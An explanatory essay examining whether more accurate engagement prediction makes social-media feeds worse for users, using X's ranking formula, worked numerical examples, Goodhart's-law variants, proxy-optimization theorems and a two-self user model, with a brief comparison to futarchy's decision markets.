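# Does better engagement prediction make recommender systems worse for their users, and what would that imply for decision markets?

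## How feeds rank content, and what is claimed about better prediction

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock, such as posts, videos, songs or products, and orders them for a particular user. On social media the result is the feed. The simplest kind, a reverse-chronological feed, lists the newest posts from the accounts a user follows and involves no prediction. Most large platforms now put first whatever a statistical model expects the user to react to by clicking, watching, replying, liking or sharing. The industry calls these reactions engagement, and the practice is engagement-based ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a day of discussion with people from seven large platforms, dates the switch to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 at Reddit.

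The companies have a commercial reason for ranking this way. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and those users saw roughly 38 per cent fewer posts a day. But a platform can count engagement, not what users get out of the feed, and some researchers and journalists now hold that the better a model predicts engagement, the worse the feed serves its users.

### From a pool of posts to a sorted list

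X publishes code for its "For You" feed, and the notes to the May 2026 release describe the stages (X, 2026). The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find these, a retrieval model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

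A second model takes the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different reactions. Most are welcome ones, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or a pause to read. Four are not: the user may mark the post "not interested", mute the author, block the author or report the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

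score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The company chooses the weights in this formula, whereas the probabilities are a model's estimates and can be right or wrong. In August 2026 Social Media Today reported that X's code gave about 20 points for copying a post's link, 40 times as much as for a like, and about 5 for a reply. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code in early December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 points, "not interested" at −55.72 and a report at −234. At those weights, a report predicted with certainty would cancel about 330 likes predicted with certainty. Such numbers go out of date quickly. Twitter had already revised its published table once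 when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* examined the company's 2023 release. There is also no agreed way to find the best weights, even if the goal is only the commercial one of keeping users on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an unsolved statistical problem, and they add that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms, some of them scores for the quality of a post.

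An example with invented numbers shows how the sum can rank the wrong post first for a user. The feed has two candidates for the top spot: a friend's news about her first week in a new job, and a stranger's jibe at the political party the user votes for. If asked in a calm moment, the user would choose the friend's news and be happy never to see the jibe.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's news | Stranger's jibe |
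|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 2% |
| Reply | 10 | 2% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 1% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The friend's news gets 0.30 from likes and 0.20 from replies, minus 0.20 for the chance of a "not interested", for a total of 0.30. The jibe gets almost nothing from likes, but the user finds it hard not to reply to such posts, and a 12 per cent chance of a reply at a weight of 10 adds 1.20. After a deduction of 0.60, the jibe scores about 0.60 and ranks above the friend's news.

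Something like this seems to have happened at X. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding angrily. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X responded by giving the reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, by Bier's own estimate. In the example, the same boost would lift the friend's news from 0.30 to 3.10. As Bier describes it, the remedy changed how much a predicted reply counts without changing how accurate the prediction is.

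### What the score stands in for

Prediction accuracy here means how closely predicted engagement matches actual engagement. A model that predicted the average reply rate for every post would be right on average but useless for ranking. A more accurate model better estimates how a particular user will respond to each post. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a post is good for the user, so a model that correctly predicts an angry reply counts as accurate.

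Engagement is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal it is meant to track. The goal is users' welfare, which can mean what they would choose on reflection, how satisfied they say they are, or their broader wellbeing, such as mood or mental health. These standards can conflict. For example, a reader may, on reflection, want to read news of a war even though it makes them feel worse. Some standards are also harder to measure than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom move satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, which is one reason so much research asks users about single posts.

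Proxy damage is the welfare lost because choices followed the proxy rather than the goal. If the user in the example would, on reflection, score the friend's news at +2 and the jibe at −1, ranking the jibe first causes 3 points of proxy damage.

The case for using engagement rests on revealed preferences, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists have long used this idea. Behaviour can seem better evidence than what people say, and someone who spends an hour a day on cooking videos presumably likes them. But people also act on impulse. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. In their example, the maker sells it like any other appliance, so that nobody profits from overeating. Yet an owner who finishes every bag of crisps at midnight and regrets it in the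 morning will still end up with a pantry full of crisps. Recommenders have the same defect, because people "can click mindlessly", as the paper's abstract puts it, and designers train recommenders on those clicks to learn about preferences.

Engagement can be ambiguous as well as impulsive. A like on a photograph of a singer at an awards show could be for the singer, the show or the dress. Cunningham and colleagues use this ambiguity to explain why platforms also run surveys. They add that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, so those users' behaviour is overrepresented in the data.

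Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Researchers can survey a random sample of users and ask directly whether they want to see more posts like the one shown. But people misremember, guess, or describe the reader they would like to be, and someone who asks for more foreign news and less gossip may scroll past the foreign news. People also get tired. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked each participant about some twenty tweets in a row, and although they excluded anyone who failed an attention check, they concede that fatigue may have affected the answers. A gap between what people click and what they say is evidence of proxy damage only to the extent that the answers are the better guide to welfare, and the gap alone doesn't show whether they are.

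### Three claims about engagement and welfare

Critics of engagement-based ranking make at least three different claims, often in the same paragraph.

The divergence claim is that engagement and user welfare diverge for some content. The existence of clickbait is enough to establish this, as WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* observes. It is harder to say how often they diverge. Many of the platform staff who met with Cunningham and colleagues reported that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, and an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found the same using the company's own scoring system. But a post's quality score is the same for every user, so it is at best a rough guide to how the post affects a given user. Also, if a feed admits posts that are either very engaging or very good, engagement and quality will be negatively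 related among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

The ranking claim is that ranking by predicted engagement serves users worse than some alternative. The result of a test can depend on which alternative and which posts are compared. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users. The users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets lower.

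The accuracy claim is that more accurate engagement prediction increases proxy damage when the target is held fixed, meaning that the reactions and their weights stay the same and only the model that estimates the probabilities improves. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, comes closest to asserting this. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system trained for accuracy will therefore favour posts that set off such reactions, and users' responses then become training data that strengthens the tilt. Lerman rejects the view that feeds do harm because their predictions about users are not yet accurate enough, and writes that better prediction of a misaligned objective "does not reduce misalignment—it may accelerate it".

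The first half of that sentence is clearly right in one respect: a better model will not correct weights that reward the wrong things. But the harm to users depends on which posts rank highest, so it can rise or fall even if the weights stay the same. Lerman describes a mechanism by which the harm would rise but does not test whether it does.

The worked example shows why better prediction could either increase or reduce the damage. Suppose an early, crude model puts the chance that the user replies to the jibe at 4 per cent. The jibe then scores −0.18, the friend's news wins with 0.30, and there is no damage. A better model corrects the estimate to the true figure of 12 per cent, and the jibe takes the top place, as the accuracy claim would lead one to expect. A still better model also corrects the chance that the user replies to this friend, from 2 per cent to 10. The friend's news rises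 to 1.10 and wins again. Accuracy improved at each step and the weights never changed, but the damage went from nothing to 3 points and back to nothing. The divergence claim was true throughout, because the user was always more likely to reply to the unwanted jibe than to like it.

Evidence for the ranking claim does not establish the accuracy claim, for a related reason. It compares two feeds, while the accuracy claim is about what happens as one feed's predictions improve. A ranked feed might be worse than a chronological one at every level of accuracy and still get better as its model does, or it might be better than the chronological feed and be getting worse. The two feeds also differ in much more than prediction. The ranked one usually includes strangers' posts, uses weights the company chose and applies many quality rules, and any of these could explain why users like it less. Users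 might even like it less because its predictions are too poor, which is the view that Lerman rejects. A direct test would keep the pool of posts and the weights the same, give some users a better model and others a worse one, and measure welfare by a standard chosen in advance.

Public accounts often skip this step. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, reports as a research finding that X's algorithm strays further from users' real concerns as it gets better at interpreting their behavior. The underlying study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 X users with the values those users professed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You". This is evidence about divergence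 and, if feeds should be judged by their fit with professed values, about ranking. But the study did not compare versions of the same feed that differed in how well they interpret users' behavior.

### Decision markets and futarchy

The same question arises for futarchy, a form of government built on decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. A decision market's prices forecast an outcome conditional on each available decision. For example, traders might bet on what average income will be in ten years if a tax bill passes, and separately on what it will be if the bill fails. The organisers cancel all bets on whichever does not happen. Under futarchy, people vote on a welfare metric, an official number meant to capture how well the country is doing, and the government adopts the policies that the markets forecast will raise it. Policies correspond to posts in a feed, market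 prices to the model's predictions, and the welfare metric to the weighted sum of engagement. Any such metric will leave out some of what voters care about, just as clicks and replies leave out some of what users care about. Skilled traders, including AI systems, would make the prices forecast the metric more accurately, but this may not be an improvement if the accuracy claim holds for feeds for reasons that also apply to policy. Platforms have spent years choosing what to show by forecasts of an imperfect number, at enormous scale, so their record is some of the best evidence available on whether more accurate forecasts of such a number lead to worse choices.

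## When more accurate prediction of a proxy lowers the real goal

The example of the friend's news and the stranger's jibe had a pool of only two posts, and whether the damage occurred depended on which estimate the model corrected first. A real feed draws on a large pool, so the relevant measure is the average quality of the posts that reach the top. Plant and animal breeders have a formula for this kind of problem because they also select by one trait hoping to improve another. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*, for example, uses it to estimate how the taste of apples would change if a breeding programme selected by instrument readings.

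### The selection formula

Suppose each post has two properties the platform cannot observe. Its value, V, is how good the post is for the user, by whichever standard of welfare one adopts. Its pull, D, is everything else that makes the user react, such as outrage or a headline that withholds the point. Engagement is the sum of the two, E = V + D. The platform uses a predictor, S, to score every post and shows the posts with the highest scores.

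Suppose also that all these quantities follow bell-shaped normal distributions with an average of zero. A post's expected value then rises in a straight line with its score, at a rate of Cov(S,V)/Var(S). The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together, and the variance, Var, measures how widely one of them spreads. The chosen posts have an average score of i × SD(S). Here SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and i is the selection intensity, which depends only on how small a share the platform chooses. Multiplying the two gives:

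mean V of the chosen posts = i × Cov(S,V) / SD(S)

The table in *Appendix*, from the Dutch agriculture site Groen Kennisnet, lists i as 0.798 for the top half of a pool, 1.755 for the top tenth and 2.665 for the top hundredth. Replacing V with D or E gives the mean pull or mean engagement of the chosen posts.

In this hypothetical example, value and pull are independent, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively, and the feed shows the top tenth of the pool.

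A crude predictor might use only data on which people and subjects the user cares about. It estimates value with some error, so its score is S = V + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. Because it does not measure pull, its correlation with engagement is only 0.32. The posts it selects have a mean value of 1.755 × 1/√2, or 1.24, and a mean pull of zero.

If a perfect predictor, S = V + D, replaces it, the covariance with value is still 1, but the standard deviation of the scores rises to √5. The mean value of the chosen posts falls to 0.78, and their mean pull is 3.14. Engagement more than triples, from 1.24 to 3.92. Choosing by value itself would give a mean value of 1.755, so the shortfall grows from 0.51 to 0.97.

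So far, pull has harmed users only by crowding out better posts. If it also hurts them directly, so that welfare is V − 0.3D, changing the predictor lowers mean welfare from 1.24 to −0.16, which is below the zero expected from a feed of randomly drawn posts.

Better prediction can just as easily raise the value of the chosen posts. Suppose the old predictor was S = E + noise, with a noise variance of 45. It reflects value and pull in the same proportions as engagement does, but the random error is much larger than either. Its correlation with engagement is again 0.32, yet the mean value of its chosen posts is only 0.25. Removing the noise raises that mean to 0.78.

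| Predictor | Correlation with engagement | Mean engagement | Mean value | Mean pull | Welfare if pull harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value + noise | 0.32 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Engagement + noise | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 3.92 | 0.78 | 3.14 | −0.16 |

The two imperfect predictors are equally accurate and earn the platform the same engagement, so the platform would not be able to distinguish them by its usual metrics. Replacing one with a perfect predictor reduces the value the user gets by more than a third, while replacing the other triples it.

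### What the model learns, and what it learns it about

The accuracy claim therefore also needs an assumption about how much of the gain in accuracy comes from predicting value and how much from predicting pull. Let v be the part of the variance in value that a well-calibrated model can predict, and d the part of the variance in pull that it can predict. The mean value of the chosen posts is then i × v/√(v + d). Predicting value better always raises this mean, while predicting pull better always lowers it. If the model improves at both at once, mean value falls only when d grows more than 1 + 2d/v times as fast as v. This threshold is 1 when the model can't yet predict any of the variance in pull (d = 0), and 3 when it already predicts equal amounts of each (d = v).

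The order in which a model learns also matters. If the crude model in the example first learned everything about value, the correlation between its predictions and engagement would rise from 0.32 to 0.45, and mean value would rise from 1.24 to 1.755. If it then learned about pull, the correlation would rise to 1 and mean value would fall to 0.78. Anyone who compared only the first and last models would conclude that accuracy is harmful, although the first improvement in accuracy raised mean value substantially.

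Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, which suggests that models learn mostly about pull. But if pull is easy to predict, even an early model will have captured most of it, and later gains must come from the reactions that are hard to predict, which on Lerman's account are the considered ones. Those gains would raise mean value. Experiments are needed to find out whether feed algorithms learn mostly about pull or about considered reactions as they improve.

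Better prediction can also harm users in a second way, which doesn't depend on what the model learns. If engagement and welfare are negatively correlated in the pool, removing even pure noise hurts the user. In the example where pull harms, the covariance between engagement and welfare is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, and in the table, welfare falls from −0.05 to −0.16 as noise is removed. If each unit of pull lowered the user's welfare by 0.2 instead of 0.3, the covariance would be +0.2 and the same improvement in prediction would help. Removing noise becomes harmful once the loss per unit of pull exceeds 0.25.

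If engagement is negatively correlated with value to users and the model's only error is noise, a feed ranked by predicted engagement is worse for users than a random one, however accurate the model is. A less accurate model would reduce the harm but still wouldn't beat random selection, so the sensible remedy is to change what the feed optimizes for. The negative relation that platform staff reported to Cunningham and colleagues doesn't settle whether feeds are in this position, because the correlation that matters is the one among candidate items before ranking.

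### Goodhart's law and the extremes

Researchers usually discuss failures of this kind as examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

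Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average at basketball, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that in the simplest model, where the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise, selection still raises the goal, though the goal falls short of the measure. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post on the same problem, calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimizing for almost the right thing is worse than not optimizing at all. In the feed example, the perfect predictor also beats random choice, 0.78 to zero, as long as pull is harmless. As the example showed, regressional Goodhart can make a feed with more accurate predictions worse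 than one with less accurate predictions, but it doesn't make the feed worse than one with no ranking.

Most of this literature is about selecting more strictly by a fixed measure, which is not quite the same as predicting the measure better. The two are equivalent when the predictor's only error is noise. The chosen posts then have a mean engagement of i × r × SD(E), where i is the selection intensity and r is the predictor's correlation with engagement, so raising r has the same effect on mean engagement as raising i. Improving accuracy is much more effective, though. Stricter selection alone would need an intensity of about 5.55 to raise mean engagement from the noisy predictor's 1.24 to the perfect predictor's 3.92, and even choosing one post in ten thousand gives an intensity of only 3.96. Results about very strict selection are therefore relevant to better prediction, but only when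 the improvement comes from removing noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind gauges that may read too low in winds beyond their design tolerance. A feed might have the same problem if moderate engagement is a sign of interest and very high engagement a sign of compulsion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the welfare from a post with engagement E is E − 0.25E², which rises until E reaches 2 units and then falls. If the spread of engagement is the same as before and the predictor's only error is noise, mean welfare is −0.29 when the correlation between prediction and engagement is 0.32, +0.12 when it is 0.70, and −0.14 when it is 1. Engagement and welfare are positively correlated across the whole pool, and the model doesn't favour pull over value.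 Yet accuracy helps only up to a correlation of about 0.70 and hurts beyond it, because only an accurate model can fill the feed with posts of very high engagement. The perfect predictor still does far better than random choice, which would average −1.25.

*Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. A platform that tested a modest improvement at an accuracy of 0.5 would find that it helped, but could not tell from that test what would happen at 0.9.

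Assuming normal distributions also understates how badly strict selection can turn out. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) vary the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If the discrepancy is normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If it follows a power law, under which enormous values are much more common, strict selection can be counterproductive. In one of their cases, where the goal lies between 0 and 1, the average goal value of the selected candidates rises at first as selection tightens, then drops sharply and ends at the level random choice would give. An enormous score almost certainly comes from the discrepancy, so it no longer contains any information about the goal.

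A rule of thumb derived for such cases limits how strictly to select. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selection should be no stricter than the top 49 per cent, and if it is 0.99, no stricter than the top 14 per cent. But the rule depends on the goal having an upper limit. In a worked example where the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal both follow power laws, and the discrepancy has the thicker tail, the strong effect begins only at around the top one in four million.

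It's unclear whether this applies to feeds. X scores each post with a weighted sum of probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so the score is bounded. Heavy tails are more plausible for totals such as the number of people a viral post reaches.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume in most of their cases that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. For normal variables they find that, as the threshold m on the measure rises, the average goal among the items above it approaches

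m × (Var(goal) + Cov(goal, discrepancy)) / Var(measure)

They prove this for goals that vary more than the discrepancy, which makes the fraction always positive. The goal then rises without limit even as its correlation with the measure among the top items vanishes. They call this outcome benign. The feed in which pull harms does not meet that condition. Its welfare has a variance of 1.36, the discrepancy between engagement and welfare has a variance of 6.76, and their covariance is −1.56. Since the variables are normal, the fraction still applies, and it equals −0.2/5. Raising the engagement threshold by one unit therefore lowers the user's welfare by about 0.04. A proxy can thus do harm without heavy tails if the discrepancy is large and tends to be highest where the goal is lowest.

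They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal go with low values of the goal. Strict selection on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, which is the opposite of what the earlier results suggest. How the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other can therefore matter more than how thick the tails are.

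### When the pool itself changes

The analysis so far assumes that the pool of posts and the user stay fixed. Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure changes its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, after which their scores on two tests are less correlated than before. A platform that autoplays the next video will likewise record more watch time without any change in what users like.

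El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender with a related problem. Each item is a number, and the user has an underlying taste of 0.2. After every item the user says whether the next should be higher or lower, but the answer drifts towards what the user has already seen. The designer tests candidate programs on a simulated user, whose tastes drift much less than a real user's, and picks the one that scores best. Across 100,000 programs, simulated and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, but the program with the best simulated score, 61,099, delivers a real satisfaction of only 986. The best available program would have delivered 56,539. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress, the simulation is suggestive at most. It also gives little support to the claim that predicting a proxy more accurately can lower the real goal, because a more accurate forecast of how users respond would have prevented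 the failure.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people, with their own aims, adapt to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, some social media authors learn that provocation earns replies, as seems to have happened with ragebait at X. A more accurate model more reliably promotes posts that will attract replies, which gives authors more reason to write them. But it also makes it harder to gain reach with posts that only look likely to attract replies. Formal models of competing authors can show which effect is larger under given assumptions.

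### Proxies that leave something out

The proxy in the selection formula adds pull to value, but a proxy could also leave out some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimizer with a proxy of this second kind. The state of the world is a list of features, and people are better off with more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another, and every feature has a lower bound. The optimizer shifts resources step by step until the proxy is as high as it can be.

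The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose an omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The optimizer could cut it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. If the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, optimizing the proxy raises true utility for a while, but utility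 then levels off and falls quickly. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 units of each feature. If no feature can go below zero, optimizing the proxy ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

The second theorem describes how far optimizing a proxy can lower utility. It requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that, for any given standard, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that standard. If compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough.

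Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) starts from that proviso. Its example has two features, happiness and beauty, and true utility is their sum. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, where x is happiness, y is beauty, and neither is negative. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty, for a utility of 4.25. If the world began at 3 and 3, with a utility of 6, this is a clear loss. If it began at 2 and 2, with a utility of 4, this is a slight improvement, even though the example satisfies compactness.

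In the second case, the harm is limited because beauty has a floor. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however much beauty the optimizer gives up for it. If beauty could fall to −3, the process would end with a utility of about 1.3, and if it could fall to −10, with about −5.7. The unlimited harm in the theorem therefore requires a feature that can get very much worse. Whether a feed can cause such a decline for a user depends on the feature. Diversity of content has an obvious floor, at which every post is the same, while a user's mental health may have a much lower one.

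Neth also finds compactness too demanding, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Transforming the utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change how it ranks the states. Compactness then fails, but the optimizer still ends in the same bad state.

Neth instead proposes two conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. The first theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy will miss the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and compares outcomes with the status quo. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number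 of publications. The department might benefit from trading a little significance for more papers, but if any number of papers with no significance would be worse than the present mix, maximizing publications will eventually leave it worse off than it is now.

Two measures of loss go with these conditions. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the proxy's end state is than the best feasible state. It is 2.40 in the example and is the same as the proxy damage defined earlier. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the proxy's end state is than the status quo. It is 1.75 when the example starts at 3 and 3, and −0.25, a gain, when it starts at 2 and 2. Critics who say that an engagement-based feed is worse than the chronological feed it replaced are claiming an actual proxy loss, and evidence of an ideal proxy loss is not enough to support that claim.

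Neither Neth's conditions nor the original theorems establish that more accurate prediction lowers utility, because they describe where optimization ends and not the path to it. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, an optimizer could first raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes utility from 4 to 6. It would then give up beauty for more happiness, and utility would fall to 4.25. An optimizer that stopped after the first stage would do better than one that finished. If inaccurate forecasts are what stop it, more accuracy helps in the first stage and does harm in the second. Neth stresses that the results hold only in the long run. The model also lets the optimizer move to any feasible state, while a feed can choose only among posts that somebody has written. The available posts may not allow the worst state, at least until authors adapt.

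Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the optimizer hold constant the features the proxy omits, or that people keep revising the proxy towards whatever currently matters most. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring the things that were too hard to measure when the proxy was chosen. He prefers to optimize for a while and stop when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that is hard to know for feeds, because effects on satisfaction and wellbeing are so hard to detect.

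### Efficiency and overfitting

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes a much broader version of the accuracy claim, which he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law. He argues that when people become very efficient at pursuing a proxy, results on the real goal get worse, often worse than if they had done nothing. His model is overfitting, in which a program trained on a limited set of examples keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones. He sees the same pattern in schools that teach to the test and in scientists who collect publications.

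In overfitting, the proxy is performance on the training examples, which contain both a general pattern and accidents of the sample. The program learns the pattern first and can then improve further on those examples only by learning the accidents. This matches the case in which a model learns about value and then about pull, and the formula gives the same rise and fall in the real goal. The analogy therefore holds wherever a model finishes learning the useful part of the proxy before the useless part. Sohl-Dickstein gives good reasons to expect that order in machine learning, but he assumes it when he extends the argument to society, and for a feed the order might be the reverse.

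Overfitting also makes an engagement model less accurate by the definition used here, because engineers judge the model by how well it predicts reactions that were not in its training data. The gap that matters for users is between engagement and welfare, and it would remain even if the model never overfitted.

Some of Sohl-Dickstein's remedies help only in some cases, for the same reason. One is to inject noise, which makes overfitting harder. Adding noise of variance 45 to the perfect predictor in the feed example cuts mean value from 0.78 to 0.25. If pull is harmful enough to make the correlation between engagement and welfare negative, the noise raises mean value, but only from −0.16 to −0.05, which is still worse than random choice. Where very high engagement is a bad sign, moderate noise helps by keeping the feed away from the extremes.

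Sohl-Dickstein also reports that in machine learning the damage doesn't always keep growing as models become more powerful. In his demonstration with ten data points, a model with 4 parameters gives a smooth approximation, one with 10 fits every point but swings wildly between them, and one with 10,000 fits every point and is smooth again. The largest model can match the training examples without behaving strangely elsewhere. But a feed has a limited number of places at the top, so no matter how large the model is, a place that goes to the stranger's jibe can't also go to the friend's news.

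## Models of users and platforms in which engagement and welfare separate

The selection formula assumes that some of what makes people react to a post is pull rather than value. It doesn't explain why people react to things that do them no good, or why anyone makes such things. Several models from economics and computer science explain this with users who act on impulse, tastes that wear out, or authors who write for the ranking. Engagement and welfare separate in all of them, but better prediction isn't always the cause of the harm.

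### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. The reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The platform in the model wants only to make users happy, so nobody profits from overuse, as in the smart pantry example. But the platform sees only how long people stay, and it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

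The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- The value, v, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- The outside option, W, is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else.
- The span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The user then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

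The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it gets nothing more from the content, but the user can leave only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W in lost time. Therefore:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

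The reflective self foresees the overrun, and if it expects a visit to have negative utility, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user is then interested for ten items on average. Those items are worth 10 in total, and each item of overrun subtracts 1 from that total.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
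| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would double in length, and nothing in its data would look wrong until p passed 10/11, when the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the content with the longest sessions gives the user zero utility.

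Sessions can also lengthen because the content has improved. If the platform raises v and q while p stays at zero, engagement and utility rise together. Session length alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether better content is the cause. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed for the user would have the same problem if it had only the user's behaviour to go on. Avoiding an app is also ambiguous, since a person may do so because they find it dull or too hard to put down.

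Moreishness and value often go together. A funny video makes people want another one, and it may also be more worth watching. Suppose that v equals 2 + p and the other numbers stay the same. As p increases, utility rises from 10 to a peak of 14.7 at a p of 0.68, where sessions average 12.2 items, about a fifth longer than at the start. Beyond that point the overrun grows faster than the value, and utility falls to zero at the maximum p of 0.95, where sessions average 29.5 items. A platform that increases moreishness therefore helps its users at first, but leaves them with no net benefit if it continues to the maximum.

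The model also covers design features such as autoplay and enforced breaks, whose effects depend on the content. In the first example, an autoplay feature that raised p from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the user's utility by 5 units, while one that raised p from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower it by about 0.14.

Engagement and utility can diverge even without impulse (p = 0). Content with a value of 2 and a span of 0.9 gives ten-item sessions and a utility of 10, while content with a value of 1.2 and a span of 0.95 gives twenty-item sessions and a utility of 4. A user with perfect self-control would still open an app that offered only the second kind, because it is better than the outside option, and would spend twice as long there as with the first kind for less than half the utility.

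In this model, no user ends up worse off on average than if the platform did not exist, because anyone who expected to be worse off would stay away. Users don't need to know the four quantities, but they must correctly judge what a visit is worth to them, which is hard when the feed keeps changing. In the first example, a user who thought p was 0.5 when it was 0.95 would open the app expecting to gain 9 but would lose 9.

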